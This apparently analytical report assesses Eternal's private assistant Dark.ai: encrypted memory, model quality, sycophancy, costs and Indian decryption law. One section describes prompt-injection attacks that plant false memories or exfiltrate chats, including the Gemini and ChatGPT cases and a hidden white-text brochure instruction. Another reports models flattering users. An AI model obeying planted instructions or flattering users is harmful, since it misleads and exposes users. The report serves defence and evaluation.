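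Eternal should therefore encrypt the search index as carefully as the chats. Tinfoil encrypts its index with a key derived from the user's key, according to its *Cloud sync*.

### Passkeys, PINs and lost phones

An encrypted memory stays private only if its key does. Tinfoil's app generates a random 256-bit key on the user's device. The key is too long for anyone to guess or remember, so the user needs another way to recover it if she loses her phone.

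One solution is a passkey, a login credential that a phone or password manager stores and unlocks with a face, fingerprint or device code. Many passkeys can also produce a secret value that is the same each time. The user's device turns this value into a second key and encrypts the memory key with it. The server stores only the encrypted copy, as Tinfoil's *Passkey Kit* explains. When the founder buys a new phone, her password manager copies the passkey to it, and the phone can then decrypt the memory key. Confer, Moxie Marlinspike's assistant, also derives keys from a passkey and keeps them on the device, according to heise online's *Confer*.

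The drawback is that people delete passkeys without realizing what depends on them. Cappalli, in *Please, please, please stop using passkeys for encrypting user data*, imagines a user who deletes a passkey while tidying up and finds out a year later, on a new phone, that it was her only way into her backed-up photos. Tinfoil reduces the risk by letting users protect the same key with several passkeys and save a copy of the key itself. A passkey plus a printed copy of the key in a safe seems reasonable for the founder.

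A long random recovery code works much like the printed key. A short PIN is far easier to remember, but on its own it gives almost no protection. Suppose Eternal stores

*W* = Enc(KDF(PIN), *K*),

where *K* is the memory key and KDF is a deliberately slow function that turns the PIN into an encryption key. Anyone with a copy of *W* can try every PIN until one works. There are a million six-digit PINs. If each attempt takes a laptop 0.2 seconds, then trying them all takes

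1,000,000 × 0.2 seconds = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours.

A hundred such machines would need about 33 minutes.

A PIN becomes useful if something limits the number of guesses. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant computer that can hold the missing part of the key and destroy it after, say, ten wrong PINs. Ten guesses at a random six-digit PIN have a 0.001% chance of success. But *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020) found little benefit from six digits over four when the phone limits guesses, because people tend to pick obvious six-digit PINs. An attacker who tries the most popular PINs first can guess almost 9% of users' six-digit PINs within 30 tries.

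The guess limit also has to apply to the company that runs the hardware. In Cryptography Engineering's *A bit more on Twitter/X’s new encrypted messaging*, Matthew Green criticises X for splitting users' keys among several servers that it apparently ran itself. A company that controls all the servers can switch off the limit. An X engineer later said some of the machines were HSMs, but X had published no evidence of how it set them up. Green recommends either HSMs that the company can't reprogram or servers run by separate organisations.

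Meta uses HSMs for WhatsApp backups. Meta's *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted backups* (2021) says the system makes a key permanently inaccessible after too many failed attempts. Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026) says the company has since promised to publish evidence of how it deploys each new group of HSMs. Eternal could do the same.

Customers can test Eternal's promise without understanding the encryption. Suppose the founder loses her phone, passkey, recovery code and PIN, and Eternal's support staff restore her old memories after checking her passport. The passport plays no part in the encryption, so Eternal could also restore them without her asking. A company can safely restore her account, but the old memories have to stay locked. Tinfoil does this, offering a new key and a fresh start.

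### Memories planted by someone else

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the memory, but it doesn't stop them from getting false information into it. A language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a document as one stream of text, and it sometimes follows instructions hidden in the document. This is called prompt injection. In an ordinary chat, its effect may end with the conversation, but if it plants a false memory, that memory can affect every later conversation.

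In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on Google's Gemini. He gave it a document with hidden instructions to save false facts about him once he replied with a word such as "yes". Waiting for his reply helped the attack get past a safeguard meant to stop documents from triggering actions directly. Gemini then saved to its memory that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. It notified him that it had saved something, so an attentive user could have caught the attack.

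Businesses have since tried the idea for profit. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers reported more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies over 60 days. The prompts, placed behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons, told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figures don't show how often they worked.

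The founder could lose more money to the same kind of attack. Kestrel's sales brochure could contain a hidden instruction, in white text on a white page, for her assistant to remember that auditors have confirmed Kestrel has no debt. Months later, when she has forgotten the brochure, the assistant might repeat this claim as fact. Dark.ai's TEE would encrypt the false memory just as it would a true one. Eternal could not look through customers' memories to spot the same attack on many of them, as an ordinary provider could.

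A planted instruction can also leak data. In 2024, Rehberger planted one in ChatGPT's memory that made its Mac app send later conversations to his server. OpenAI then blocked the route he used. If Dark.ai combines memory with web search, a planted memory might similarly cause it to put private details in its search terms.

The best protection is to save nothing from documents or web pages to memory unless the user approves the exact wording. Each memory should also include its source. A memory that reads "Kestrel has no debt (from Kestrel's brochure)" would do much less harm than the same claim without a source.

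### What deleting a memory removes

When the founder deletes the March chat, the cash limit may survive as a separate memory with its own embedding. It may also survive in a summary, because *Opal* regularly condenses recent items into summaries that remain useful after the originals expire. In a three-year simulation, summaries made up 16.7% of the store but 39.6% of the items retrieved for answers. *Opal* keeps links from each summary to its sources, and a delete button could use these to find and rewrite the affected summaries.

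*Opal* marks old items as expired but removes them only when an ordinary search or save brings them into the TEE, because accessing them just to delete them would reveal something about the user's activity.

Deleting a memory from backups is harder, because companies regularly copy their storage to recover from failures and rarely edit old copies to remove one item. Eternal may be unable to read a deleted memory in last month's backup, but the founder's current key would still decrypt it. Anyone who later obtained both the key and the backup could read the memory she thought she had erased.

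Eternal could solve this by encrypting each memory with its own small key and encrypting those keys with a master key. To delete one memory for good, the founder's device would create a new master key, use it to encrypt the small keys she wants to keep, and destroy the old master key. The old backup would then be unreadable, but only if every copy of the old master key is gone, including those on a tablet in a drawer and on the printed sheet in her safe.

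A dishonest or careless operator could also restore an old version of the whole store, which would bring back deleted memories. *Opal* detects this with a counter on the user's device that increases with every request. But Kaviani and colleagues treat all of a user's devices as one and leave open how several phones and laptops would keep the counter synchronized. Dark.ai would have to solve that, since power users generally own more than one device.

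### What to ask before turning it on

Eternal has not published enough for a user to answer any of these questions:

- Can she see every memory in plain words, with its source, and correct it?
- Can an uploaded file or web page add a memory without her approval?
- Does her key ever leave her devices, and if so, which software receives it and for how long?
- What would she need to recover her memories after losing every device? An email address and an identity check should not be enough.
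- After she deletes something, when do the summaries, search index and backups stop containing it in any form that her key can open?
- Can she turn memory off for a single conversation, so that the assistant neither uses old memories nor saves new ones?

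## The models, their answers and the cost of running them

Power users will keep paying for Dark.ai only if its answers compare well with those of ChatGPT and Claude, and encryption doesn't make answers better. Goyal says Dark.ai's answers are the best his team has seen from any language model. He also says they are honest, even when users won't like them.

The first claim is hard to interpret because Goyal also confides more in Dark than in other assistants. He argues that fuller questions get better answers, so Dark could impress him even with a weaker model.

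### The models Eternal could have started from

The letter's date, 21 October 2026, narrows down which open-weight model Dark might be based on. The strongest at the time was probably Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which had released the weights by 27 July. GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, was also available. Eternal had already been using Dark internally for some months, so the version Goyal praised may have been based on an older model.

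Eternal has had better options since then. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If Eternal changes its base model before launch, Goyal's October impressions will be of little use in judging the product that customers get.

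Moonshot's licence could also affect Eternal. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause about companies that run a "Model as a Service" business. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The limit applies to all revenue, including from grocery delivery. Mint puts Eternal's operating revenue for the September quarter alone at Rs 24,138 crore, or roughly $2.5 billion, which is far above the limit.

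It is less clear whether a chat assistant counts as a "Model as a Service", since the phrase may cover only companies that sell access to the model itself. K3.1 Pro has a similar condition, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must also display the model's name. Dark.ai is far smaller than that, so Eternal could use K3.1 Pro without telling customers. Some other models have fewer conditions, such as Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, which has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

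### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one on a broad set of public tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323 and was 177 days behind.

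Other estimates are a little higher. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a visual reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture.

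*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models roughly four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret. Developers can train a model, sometimes unintentionally, on questions that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its ability.

Amazon's (2026) results for Ergo, published when it released the model, are one example. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering. But both scored well below the Claude and GPT models on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon kept out of training. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud, so it is not a neutral judge, and outsiders can't check its private tasks. Still, it reported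 that its own model lost to Claude by about 20 points, and the result fits the wider pattern across the 17 benchmarks.

The table combines Amazon's results with some of Moonshot's, which IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Who reported it | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public software tasks (DeepSWE) | Amazon | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
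| Amazon's private software tasks | Amazon | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Questions about financial documents (OfficeQA Pro v2) | Moonshot | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | Moonshot | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| Expert questions with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | Moonshot | 70.0 | 67.7 | 57.2 |
| The same exam without tools | Moonshot | 51.1 | 59.8 | 53.6 |

A founder working through financial documents might do as well with Kimi as with a closed model, but a scientist, another of Goyal's intended customers, would probably do much worse. In the last two rows, Kimi comes first when it can use tools such as web search and last when it can't. If Eternal leaves out web search to stop users' plans from leaking through search terms, it gives up some of the tasks its likely base model does best.

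Kimi does less well in actual use than on public benchmarks. Agent Arena ranks models by what happens in real work sessions, including users' praise, complaints and corrections. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model but only 13th overall. In July, Zvi argued in *On Kimi K3* that the previous version also probably did better on benchmarks than in practice.

### What fine-tuning can add

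Eternal could still beat closed models at some tasks, because fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and adjusts its weights to make such answers more likely, or lets it attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. Rewarding attempts works best when software can check the result, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct.

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro mainly by giving K3 more of the second kind of training, across hundreds of subjects, though it also changed some of the model's internal layers. On Agent Arena, K3 performed 0.9% better than the average model, and K3.1 Pro performed 5.1% better.

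Outside companies can do this too, but it is expensive. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built a model on Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied (2026) reports an employee's statement that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base, which means Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot had. EconoTimes reported that Eternal's finance chief called Dark.ai's costs insignificant in the company's accounts. Eternal has therefore probably done far less additional training than Cursor. That training could change Dark.ai's tone, typical behavior and skill at a few kinds of task, but it is unlikely to have closed a general gap of three months with OpenAI and Anthropic.

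Fine-tuning is also a poor way to teach a model new facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) reports that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly this way and become more likely to make things up as they learn them. Giving the model the relevant document with the question is usually safer.

To claim credibly that its AI beats closed models, Eternal would need to name the subject tested, the base model and the exact versions of the rivals. Someone other than Eternal would need to run the test, using questions that none of the developers had seen and giving every model the same tools and reasoning time. Average scores call for caution because, as the newsletter Interconnects points out, an average across many tests can hide a dramatic difference on one of them.

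Eternal's recent testing of Ether, its product for building workplace apps, is mildly encouraging. It compared Ether with three competitors on 20 business tasks and reported a 90.6% success rate for Ether, the highest of the four. NDTV Profit's *'Rogue' Zomato Engineers Secretly Built An AI Platform* notes that Eternal ran this test itself and that Eternal says it is commissioning an independent one. Twenty tasks are too few to test a general assistant, but Dark.ai also needs an independent test.

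### How approval turns into flattery

Goyal's second claim addresses a well-known fault called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Much of it comes from the way developers train assistants. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they like better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score *r*, usually on the assumption that

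P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The developer then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best compromise gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

where *p*₀ is its probability before this training and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the founder makes a bad proposal to pay for Kestrel Foods in shares. Before training, the assistant is equally likely to praise the plan or criticise it. People prefer the praise 60% of the time, so its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If β is 0.1, the odds of praise after training are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant praises the plan 98% of the time. A stronger penalty, with β at 0.5, would reduce this to 69%. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum, but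 the example shows how a mild human preference for praise can become a strong tendency in the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model so flattering that the company began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

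Users are poor judges of flattery by AI models, as Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

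That result weakens Goyal's testimony in particular. He may be right that Dark gives excellent answers, but sycophancy distorts user satisfaction more than any other measure of an assistant. Employees testing Dark may also be reluctant to criticize a product championed by their company's founder.

### Whether a blunter model is more accurate

People might expect a franker tone to make a model more accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested a related idea, the effect of a warmer tone, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They fine-tuned five models, four of them open-weight, to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the facts the same, and then tested them on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

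The warm models gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on average. The difference grew to about 12 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. Ordinary tests of general ability showed little change, so a developer relying on them would have missed the problem.

The same team also trained models to sound colder, and these were about as accurate as the originals, in some cases more so. This suggests that warmth, rather than any change of tone, made the other models less accurate. Eternal can therefore make Dark.ai blunt without much risk to accuracy, but bluntness alone probably won't make it much more accurate than its base model. A blunt wrong answer may even be more harmful, because people tend to mistake confidence for knowledge.

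### Ways to reduce sycophancy

Eternal has not explained how it trained its models not to please users. Several methods exist, and each can go wrong in a different way.

| Method | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system prompt tells the model to be critical | It may invent objections to a sound plan, and the effect can fade in a long chat |
| Training examples | The correct answer stays the same whatever opinion the user states | The model may ignore a user who has good evidence |
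| Different rewards | Experts or software score correctness instead of appeal | It costs more, and many questions have no checkable answer |
| Neutral rewriting | The system removes the user's opinion before the model answers | It may also remove facts the model needs, and it adds a step |
| Steering | Engineers weaken the internal pattern linked to flattery | The model may become less capable |

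The most obvious danger is that Dark.ai would contradict users needlessly if Eternal rewarded it simply for disagreeing. The founder would learn as little from an assistant that attacks every plan as from one that praises every plan.

It would also be a mistake to stop the model from changing its answers when users disagree. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked three leading models questions in mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. The challenges were often correct, so these shares don't describe ordinary conversations. But training the models never to change an answer would have prevented the useful changes as well as the harmful ones.

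Steering is possible because Eternal has the weights. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues located patterns of internal activity in two small open-weight models that were linked to traits such as sycophancy. Suppressing a trait's pattern while the model ran reduced the trait but also lowered scores on a general knowledge test. They preserved more of the model's ability by adding the unwanted pattern during training, so that training pushes the model less towards learning it.

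### Candour and accuracy

A model that says what it "thinks is the truth" can still be wrong or answer without a good basis. For a founder deciding on an acquisition, an assistant that says it has no reliable figure for Kestrel's debts is more useful than one that bluntly states a plausible guess.

A useful measure is how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. Two models that know the same amount can differ greatly on this measure.

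A benchmark that reports only correct answers would give the same score to two assistants that each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, even if one answers 60% of the other 40 wrongly and the other only 5%. The first would give 24 wrong answers and decline to answer 16 questions, while the second would give two wrong answers and decline 38.

Such benchmarks also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model graded only on correct answers should always guess, like a student in an exam with no penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, then guessing pays only when the model's chance of being right is above

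*c* / (1 + *c*).

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Eternal could use a rule like this in training and tell users the confidence level it chose.

Moonshot reports good results for K3.1 Pro on its own hallucination tests. On the test without tools, where lower scores are better, K3.1 Pro scored 5.4, compared with 4.2 for GPT-6 Astra, 6.8 for Opus 5.5 and 14.8 for GLM-5.3, another possible base for Dark.ai. On a harder test with tools, the scores were 8.3 for K3.1 Pro and 5.5 for GPT-6 Astra, but 15.0 for Opus 5.5. A single hallucination score therefore means little unless the developer explains what it counts.

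### A fair test of Dark.ai

The most informative comparison would be between Dark.ai and its own base model. If both do equally well, Eternal's fine-tuning has not improved quality. The test should also include the base model with a short instruction to be frank and admit uncertainty, because anyone can write such an instruction in a minute. The leading closed models would be tested last, with the same documents and tools.

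Each question should appear in three forms. One is neutral, one comes from a user who states the correct answer, and one comes from a user who confidently states a wrong answer. Two numbers then capture the model's behaviour:

flattery = error rate when the user is wrong − error rate on the neutral form

contrariness = error rate when the user is right − error rate on the neutral form

If Dark.ai makes errors on 20% of neutral questions, 24% of those where the user is wrong and 21% of those where the user is right, it scores 4 percentage points for flattery and 1 for contrariness. A model that always disagreed would do well on flattery but badly on contrariness. Testers should record refusals to guess separately, and graders should not know which model wrote each answer.

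The test also needs enough questions. Suppose two models get different results on 20% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. With 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about

1.96 × √(0.20 / 500) = 0.039,

or 3.9 percentage points. A two-point lead would mean little. With 2,000 questions, the margin falls to about 2 points, and such a lead would only just begin to count.

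Encryption would make this test fairer than usual. When outsiders test an ordinary assistant, the company can keep their questions, which may end up in later training data. If Eternal really can't read chats, it can't recognise the test questions or train on them, and the testers could reuse them next year. Eternal might still recognise the testers' accounts, so the testers should sign up under ordinary names.

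### Improving the models without reading chats

Because Eternal can't read users' conversations, it also has a harder time finding out what Dark.ai does badly. An ordinary provider can study failed conversations, count how often users rephrase a question and train on their ratings. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may gain an advantage over open models by training directly on users' feedback. Eternal would be at the same disadvantage as the open models.

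New models from other companies will probably be Dark.ai's largest source of improvement. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a little over three months after K3, and Eternal can adopt such releases without seeing any chats. It would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests each time, because adjustments made for one model don't usually carry over to another.

Eternal could also write artificial questions, pay founders and scientists to work with a test version, and train on tasks that software can check. Users could donate individual conversations after seeing exactly what they are sending. Donated chats would not be typical, since people will rarely donate the sensitive ones that Dark.ai exists to protect.

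Simple statistics are easier to collect privately. Each phone could answer the question "Was this reply unhelpful?" with some deliberate noise. It flips a coin and tells the truth on heads. On tails, it flips again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If a share *p* of replies is really unhelpful, the share of "yes" reports will be

*q* = *p*/2 + 1/4.

If 40% of phones report "yes", about 30% of replies were unhelpful, but Eternal could not tell from any single report what that user thought. The reports would show Eternal that there was a problem with the replies, but they would not identify the problem.

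A company that trains mainly on expert judgement and checkable tasks at least avoids the kind of user ratings that made GPT-4o flatter people. Eternal's promises of privacy and frankness are more compatible with each other than either is with rapid improvement.

### What one answer costs

Moonshot's prices for K3.1 Pro are a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of an answer. The company charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These prices may include a profit or a subsidy, but they come from a company that runs the model at a large scale.

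Suppose an ordinary question, with the relevant memories and earlier messages, comes to 4,000 tokens, and the model writes 1,500 tokens, including its private reasoning. The answer costs

4,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 1,500 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.023.

In the published measurement mentioned earlier, a TEE added less than 7% overhead. Adding the full 7% raises the cost to about 2.5 cents. The overhead could be higher for a model this large, because it has to run across many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

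A hard question costs far more. If the founder attaches a lengthy term sheet and asks for careful analysis, the model might read 30,000 tokens and write 20,000, mostly reasoning. That comes to about 28 cents with the overhead. A customer who asks 20 ordinary questions and one hard one a day would cost about $23 a month. Dark.ai would lose money on this customer if it charged $20 a month, a common price for such subscriptions since OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus at that price in 2023. An ordinary provider can offset the cost of its heaviest users with many light ones, but Goyal is looking for power users.

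Long chats can also be expensive, because a TEE that stores nothing has to reread the whole conversation with each new question. In a chat of 20 questions, each 200 tokens long with an 800-token reply, the model would write 16,000 tokens but read 194,000. At Moonshot's prices, the writing costs 16 cents and the reading 39 cents. Eternal could avoid most of the rereading by letting the TEE keep its working data until the founder closes the chat, but the text would then stay in memory for longer.

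### What idle machines cost

These figures assume that Eternal's machines are as busy as Moonshot's, which they almost certainly won't be at launch. K3.1 Pro uses under 4% of its parameters for each token, so each token takes fairly little computation, but all 2.8 trillion parameters must be held in GPU memory even if only one person is online.

K3, which is the same size, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, and more for a busy service, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lists a setup with 64 or more processors. If Eternal used 64 GPUs and paid $5 an hour for each, the machines would cost $320 an hour, or $230,400 for a 30-day month. The $5 is a round figure chosen for illustration, and the total would rise or fall in proportion to it.

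In the table, each subscriber asks 20 ordinary questions a day, which produces 900,000 tokens of output a month.

| Subscribers | Average output per second | Cost per million output tokens | Machine cost per subscriber per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 347 tokens | $256 | $230 |
| 10,000 | 3,472 tokens | $25.60 | $23 |
| 25,600 | 8,889 tokens | $10 | $9 |
| 50,000 | 17,361 tokens | $5.12 | $4.61 |

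With 1,000 subscribers, Eternal would pay about 25 times Moonshot's price per token. It would need roughly 25,600 subscribers to match that price. Demand in busy hours would be well above the average, so the lower rows may need more GPUs. Starting with only eight GPUs would cut the monthly bill to $28,800, or about $29 per subscriber with 1,000 subscribers, but subscribers might have to wait for answers on a busy morning.

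The TEE adds little to this part of the cost, because a 7% loss of speed is expensive only when the machines are at full capacity, and a new service mostly pays for idle machines.

Most small companies avoid the problem by paying a provider per token. Soon after K3's release, Willison counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Eternal has promised to run its models inside its own infrastructure, so it can't send its early customers' requests to one of these providers.

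Eternal could choose a smaller model instead. Inkling-Small can run on a single GPU, which would cost $3,600 a month on the same assumption. But in Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fitted on one GPU scored 23 points below the leader, and the best that fitted in one server scored 10 points below. Costs also vary widely among large open models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that a typical task in its tests cost $0.32 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Kimi K3 cost about as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at $1.04. With one of the cheaper models, Eternal could offer a $20 subscription much more easily, but would find Goyal's claim about the best answers much harder to defend.

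## Legal orders and misuse when the company cannot read

If Dark.ai works as Goyal describes, an official who demands the founder's saved chat about Kestrel Foods will receive ciphertext. But authorities can also ask who used the service and when, request future conversations, or tell the company to change its software. Goyal's statement, "We cannot read your conversations, even if we are forced to," holds up well for saved chats but poorly if authorities demand a software change.

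| What an authority could demand | Does encryption answer it? | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats and memories | Yes, if only the user holds the key | Her own devices, and any recovery method that Eternal controls |
| Metadata | No | Account, time, network address and message sizes |
| Future chats | Mostly, while the hardware holds | Attacks that need the operator's help |
| A change to the software | No | Everything the changed version copies |

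Encryption protects saved chats best, because Eternal can hand over only what it has. Investigators would then probably turn to the founder's phone, just as investigators in the American fraud case described earlier turned to seized devices. Indian courts have disagreed about whether a suspect can be made to unlock a phone. The Karnataka High Court ruled in 2021 that a suspect can be, but a trial court in Delhi refused to order it in 2022.

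Metadata is much less protected. A typical log entry might show that the founder's account connected from Bengaluru at 23:10 on 24 March, sent two kilobytes and received nine. The entry wouldn't include the name Kestrel Foods, but if her lawyer and her co-founder were also online until midnight, an investigator would have a good idea of whom to question.

An order covering future chats would give Eternal a lawful reason, and perhaps a duty, to carry out the hardware attacks described earlier, such as putting a recording device under its own memory modules or tracking what a tokenizer reads. Without an order, Eternal would have to be dishonest to do either.

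### What section 69 can require

The main Indian power is section 69 of the Information Technology Act, 2000, which lets the central government or a state order an agency to intercept, monitor or decrypt information in any computer resource. The grounds include defence, public order and the broad category of "investigation of any offence". Refusing to help carries up to seven years in prison and a fine, according to the Income Tax Department's *Power to issue directions for interception or monitoring or decryption*.

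The duty to help falls on intermediaries and on "any person in-charge of the computer resource". Eternal will run the servers, so it would have this duty even if an AI assistant were not an intermediary. The same phrase also seems to cover the founder, because she is in charge of her phone.

A senior civil servant issues these orders without a judge's approval. Under the rules in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Information Technology (Procedure and Safeguards for Interception, Monitoring and Decryption of Information)* (2009), that official is normally the home secretary of the central government or of a state. A Ministry of Home Affairs order (2018) authorised ten agencies to use the power, including the Central Bureau of Investigation and the Delhi police commissioner.

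The rules limit these orders. The official must give reasons and first consider other ways of getting the information. An order lasts up to 60 days and can be renewed to a total of 180. A review committee meets at least every two months and can cancel it. But an order may cover a whole class of people or a subject, and the company must acknowledge it within two hours and keep it strictly confidential, so the founder would not learn of it. The most recent amendment in the official gazette, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Information Technology (Procedure and Safeguards for Interception, Monitoring and Decryption of Information)* (2024), changed only who must destroy old interception records.

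### Whether Eternal holds a key

Eternal's best legal argument rests on rule 13(3), which limits decryption orders to cases where the intermediary encrypted the information or "has control over the decryption key". Read literally, this protects a company that does not control the keys.

The word "or" is a problem for Eternal because either condition is enough. If the founder's phone encrypts a memory with a key that never leaves her devices, Eternal can fairly say that it neither encrypted the memory nor controls the key. A live answer is a harder case because Eternal's software encrypts it, on a machine Eternal owns, with a key held in Eternal's processor. A government lawyer could argue that Eternal, as the intermediary, encrypted the answer, even if nobody at Eternal can extract the key.

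If support staff can restore a customer's memories through key recovery, Eternal controls the key in any ordinary sense and can no longer rely on rule 13(3).

The rules define decryption assistance as allowing access "to the extent possible". A company with a sound design could honestly reply that no access is possible, but published attacks on TEEs show that some may be, and an agency could ask Eternal to try them. Rule 19 requires a company to supply hardware, software, firmware and technical help on request, and to let an agency install its own interception equipment. On a plain reading, that equipment could include a memory recorder like the one Chuang and colleagues built.

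Rule 13(3) also has a gap, because it mentions decryption orders but not interception orders. The rules define interception as acquiring the contents of information by any means, so that someone other than the sender or intended recipient can see them. If an altered app copied the founder's question before encrypting it, that would fit the definition without decrypting anything. Eternal would have a good argument that rule 13(3) is pointless if the government can avoid it by renaming the order. A court might accept that argument, but the text of the rules doesn't settle the matter.

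Eternal could therefore be fairly confident in defending a refusal to decrypt saved memories, but it could not promise customers that Indian law does not affect the rest of the system.

### The traceability rule and WhatsApp

India's best-known fight over encryption concerns rule 4(2) of the Information Technology Rules, 2021. A messaging service with more than five million registered users in India must be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or a competent authority orders it to. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021. According to Deccan Herald, WhatsApp argued that the rule would force it to break end-to-end encryption and would violate the privacy and free speech rights of hundreds of millions of people.

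At a hearing in April 2024, WhatsApp's lawyer said the company would have to store billions of messages for years. He added, "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes," according to India Today NE's *WhatsApp threatens to cease operations in India*. The government's lawyer stressed the importance of tracing senders in India, WhatsApp's largest market, with over 500 million users. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to Naregal (2026), *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* Naregal looks for an answer in *Podchasov v. Russia*, where the European Court of Human Rights held in 2024 that forcing a service to weaken encryption for everyone was disproportionate. Indian courts may find that ruling persuasive but need not follow it.

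The traceability rule almost certainly doesn't cover Dark.ai as announced. It applies to large social media services. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the definition of such a service as one that "primarily or solely enables online interaction between two or more users", whereas the founder is talking to a model. Shared chats or team workspaces would bring Dark.ai a little closer to the definition, but it would still need millions of Indian users for the rule to apply.

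The WhatsApp case matters to Eternal mainly because of WhatsApp's threat to leave India. WhatsApp could leave and keep most of its worldwide business. Eternal can't credibly make the same threat, because its main business is delivering food and groceries in India.

The government can also block a service under Section 69A of the Act, reproduced in UNODC's *Database of Legislation*, which allows it to stop public access to online information on grounds such as security and public order. In June 2026, MeitY banned Telegram until 22 June, and the company challenged the ban in the Delhi High Court, according to LiveLaw's *Telegram Ban Challenged* (2026). Encryption does not protect a service from a ban, and the prospect of one gives officials leverage in private talks with a company.

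### The logs that Eternal must keep

Indian cybersecurity rules limit Eternal's freedom over metadata. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, requires every company to log all its computer systems, keep the logs for a rolling 180 days and hand them over on demand. The *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), which set this requirement, also give companies six hours to report security incidents, including attacks on AI systems. CERT-In can ask for information in nearly real time.

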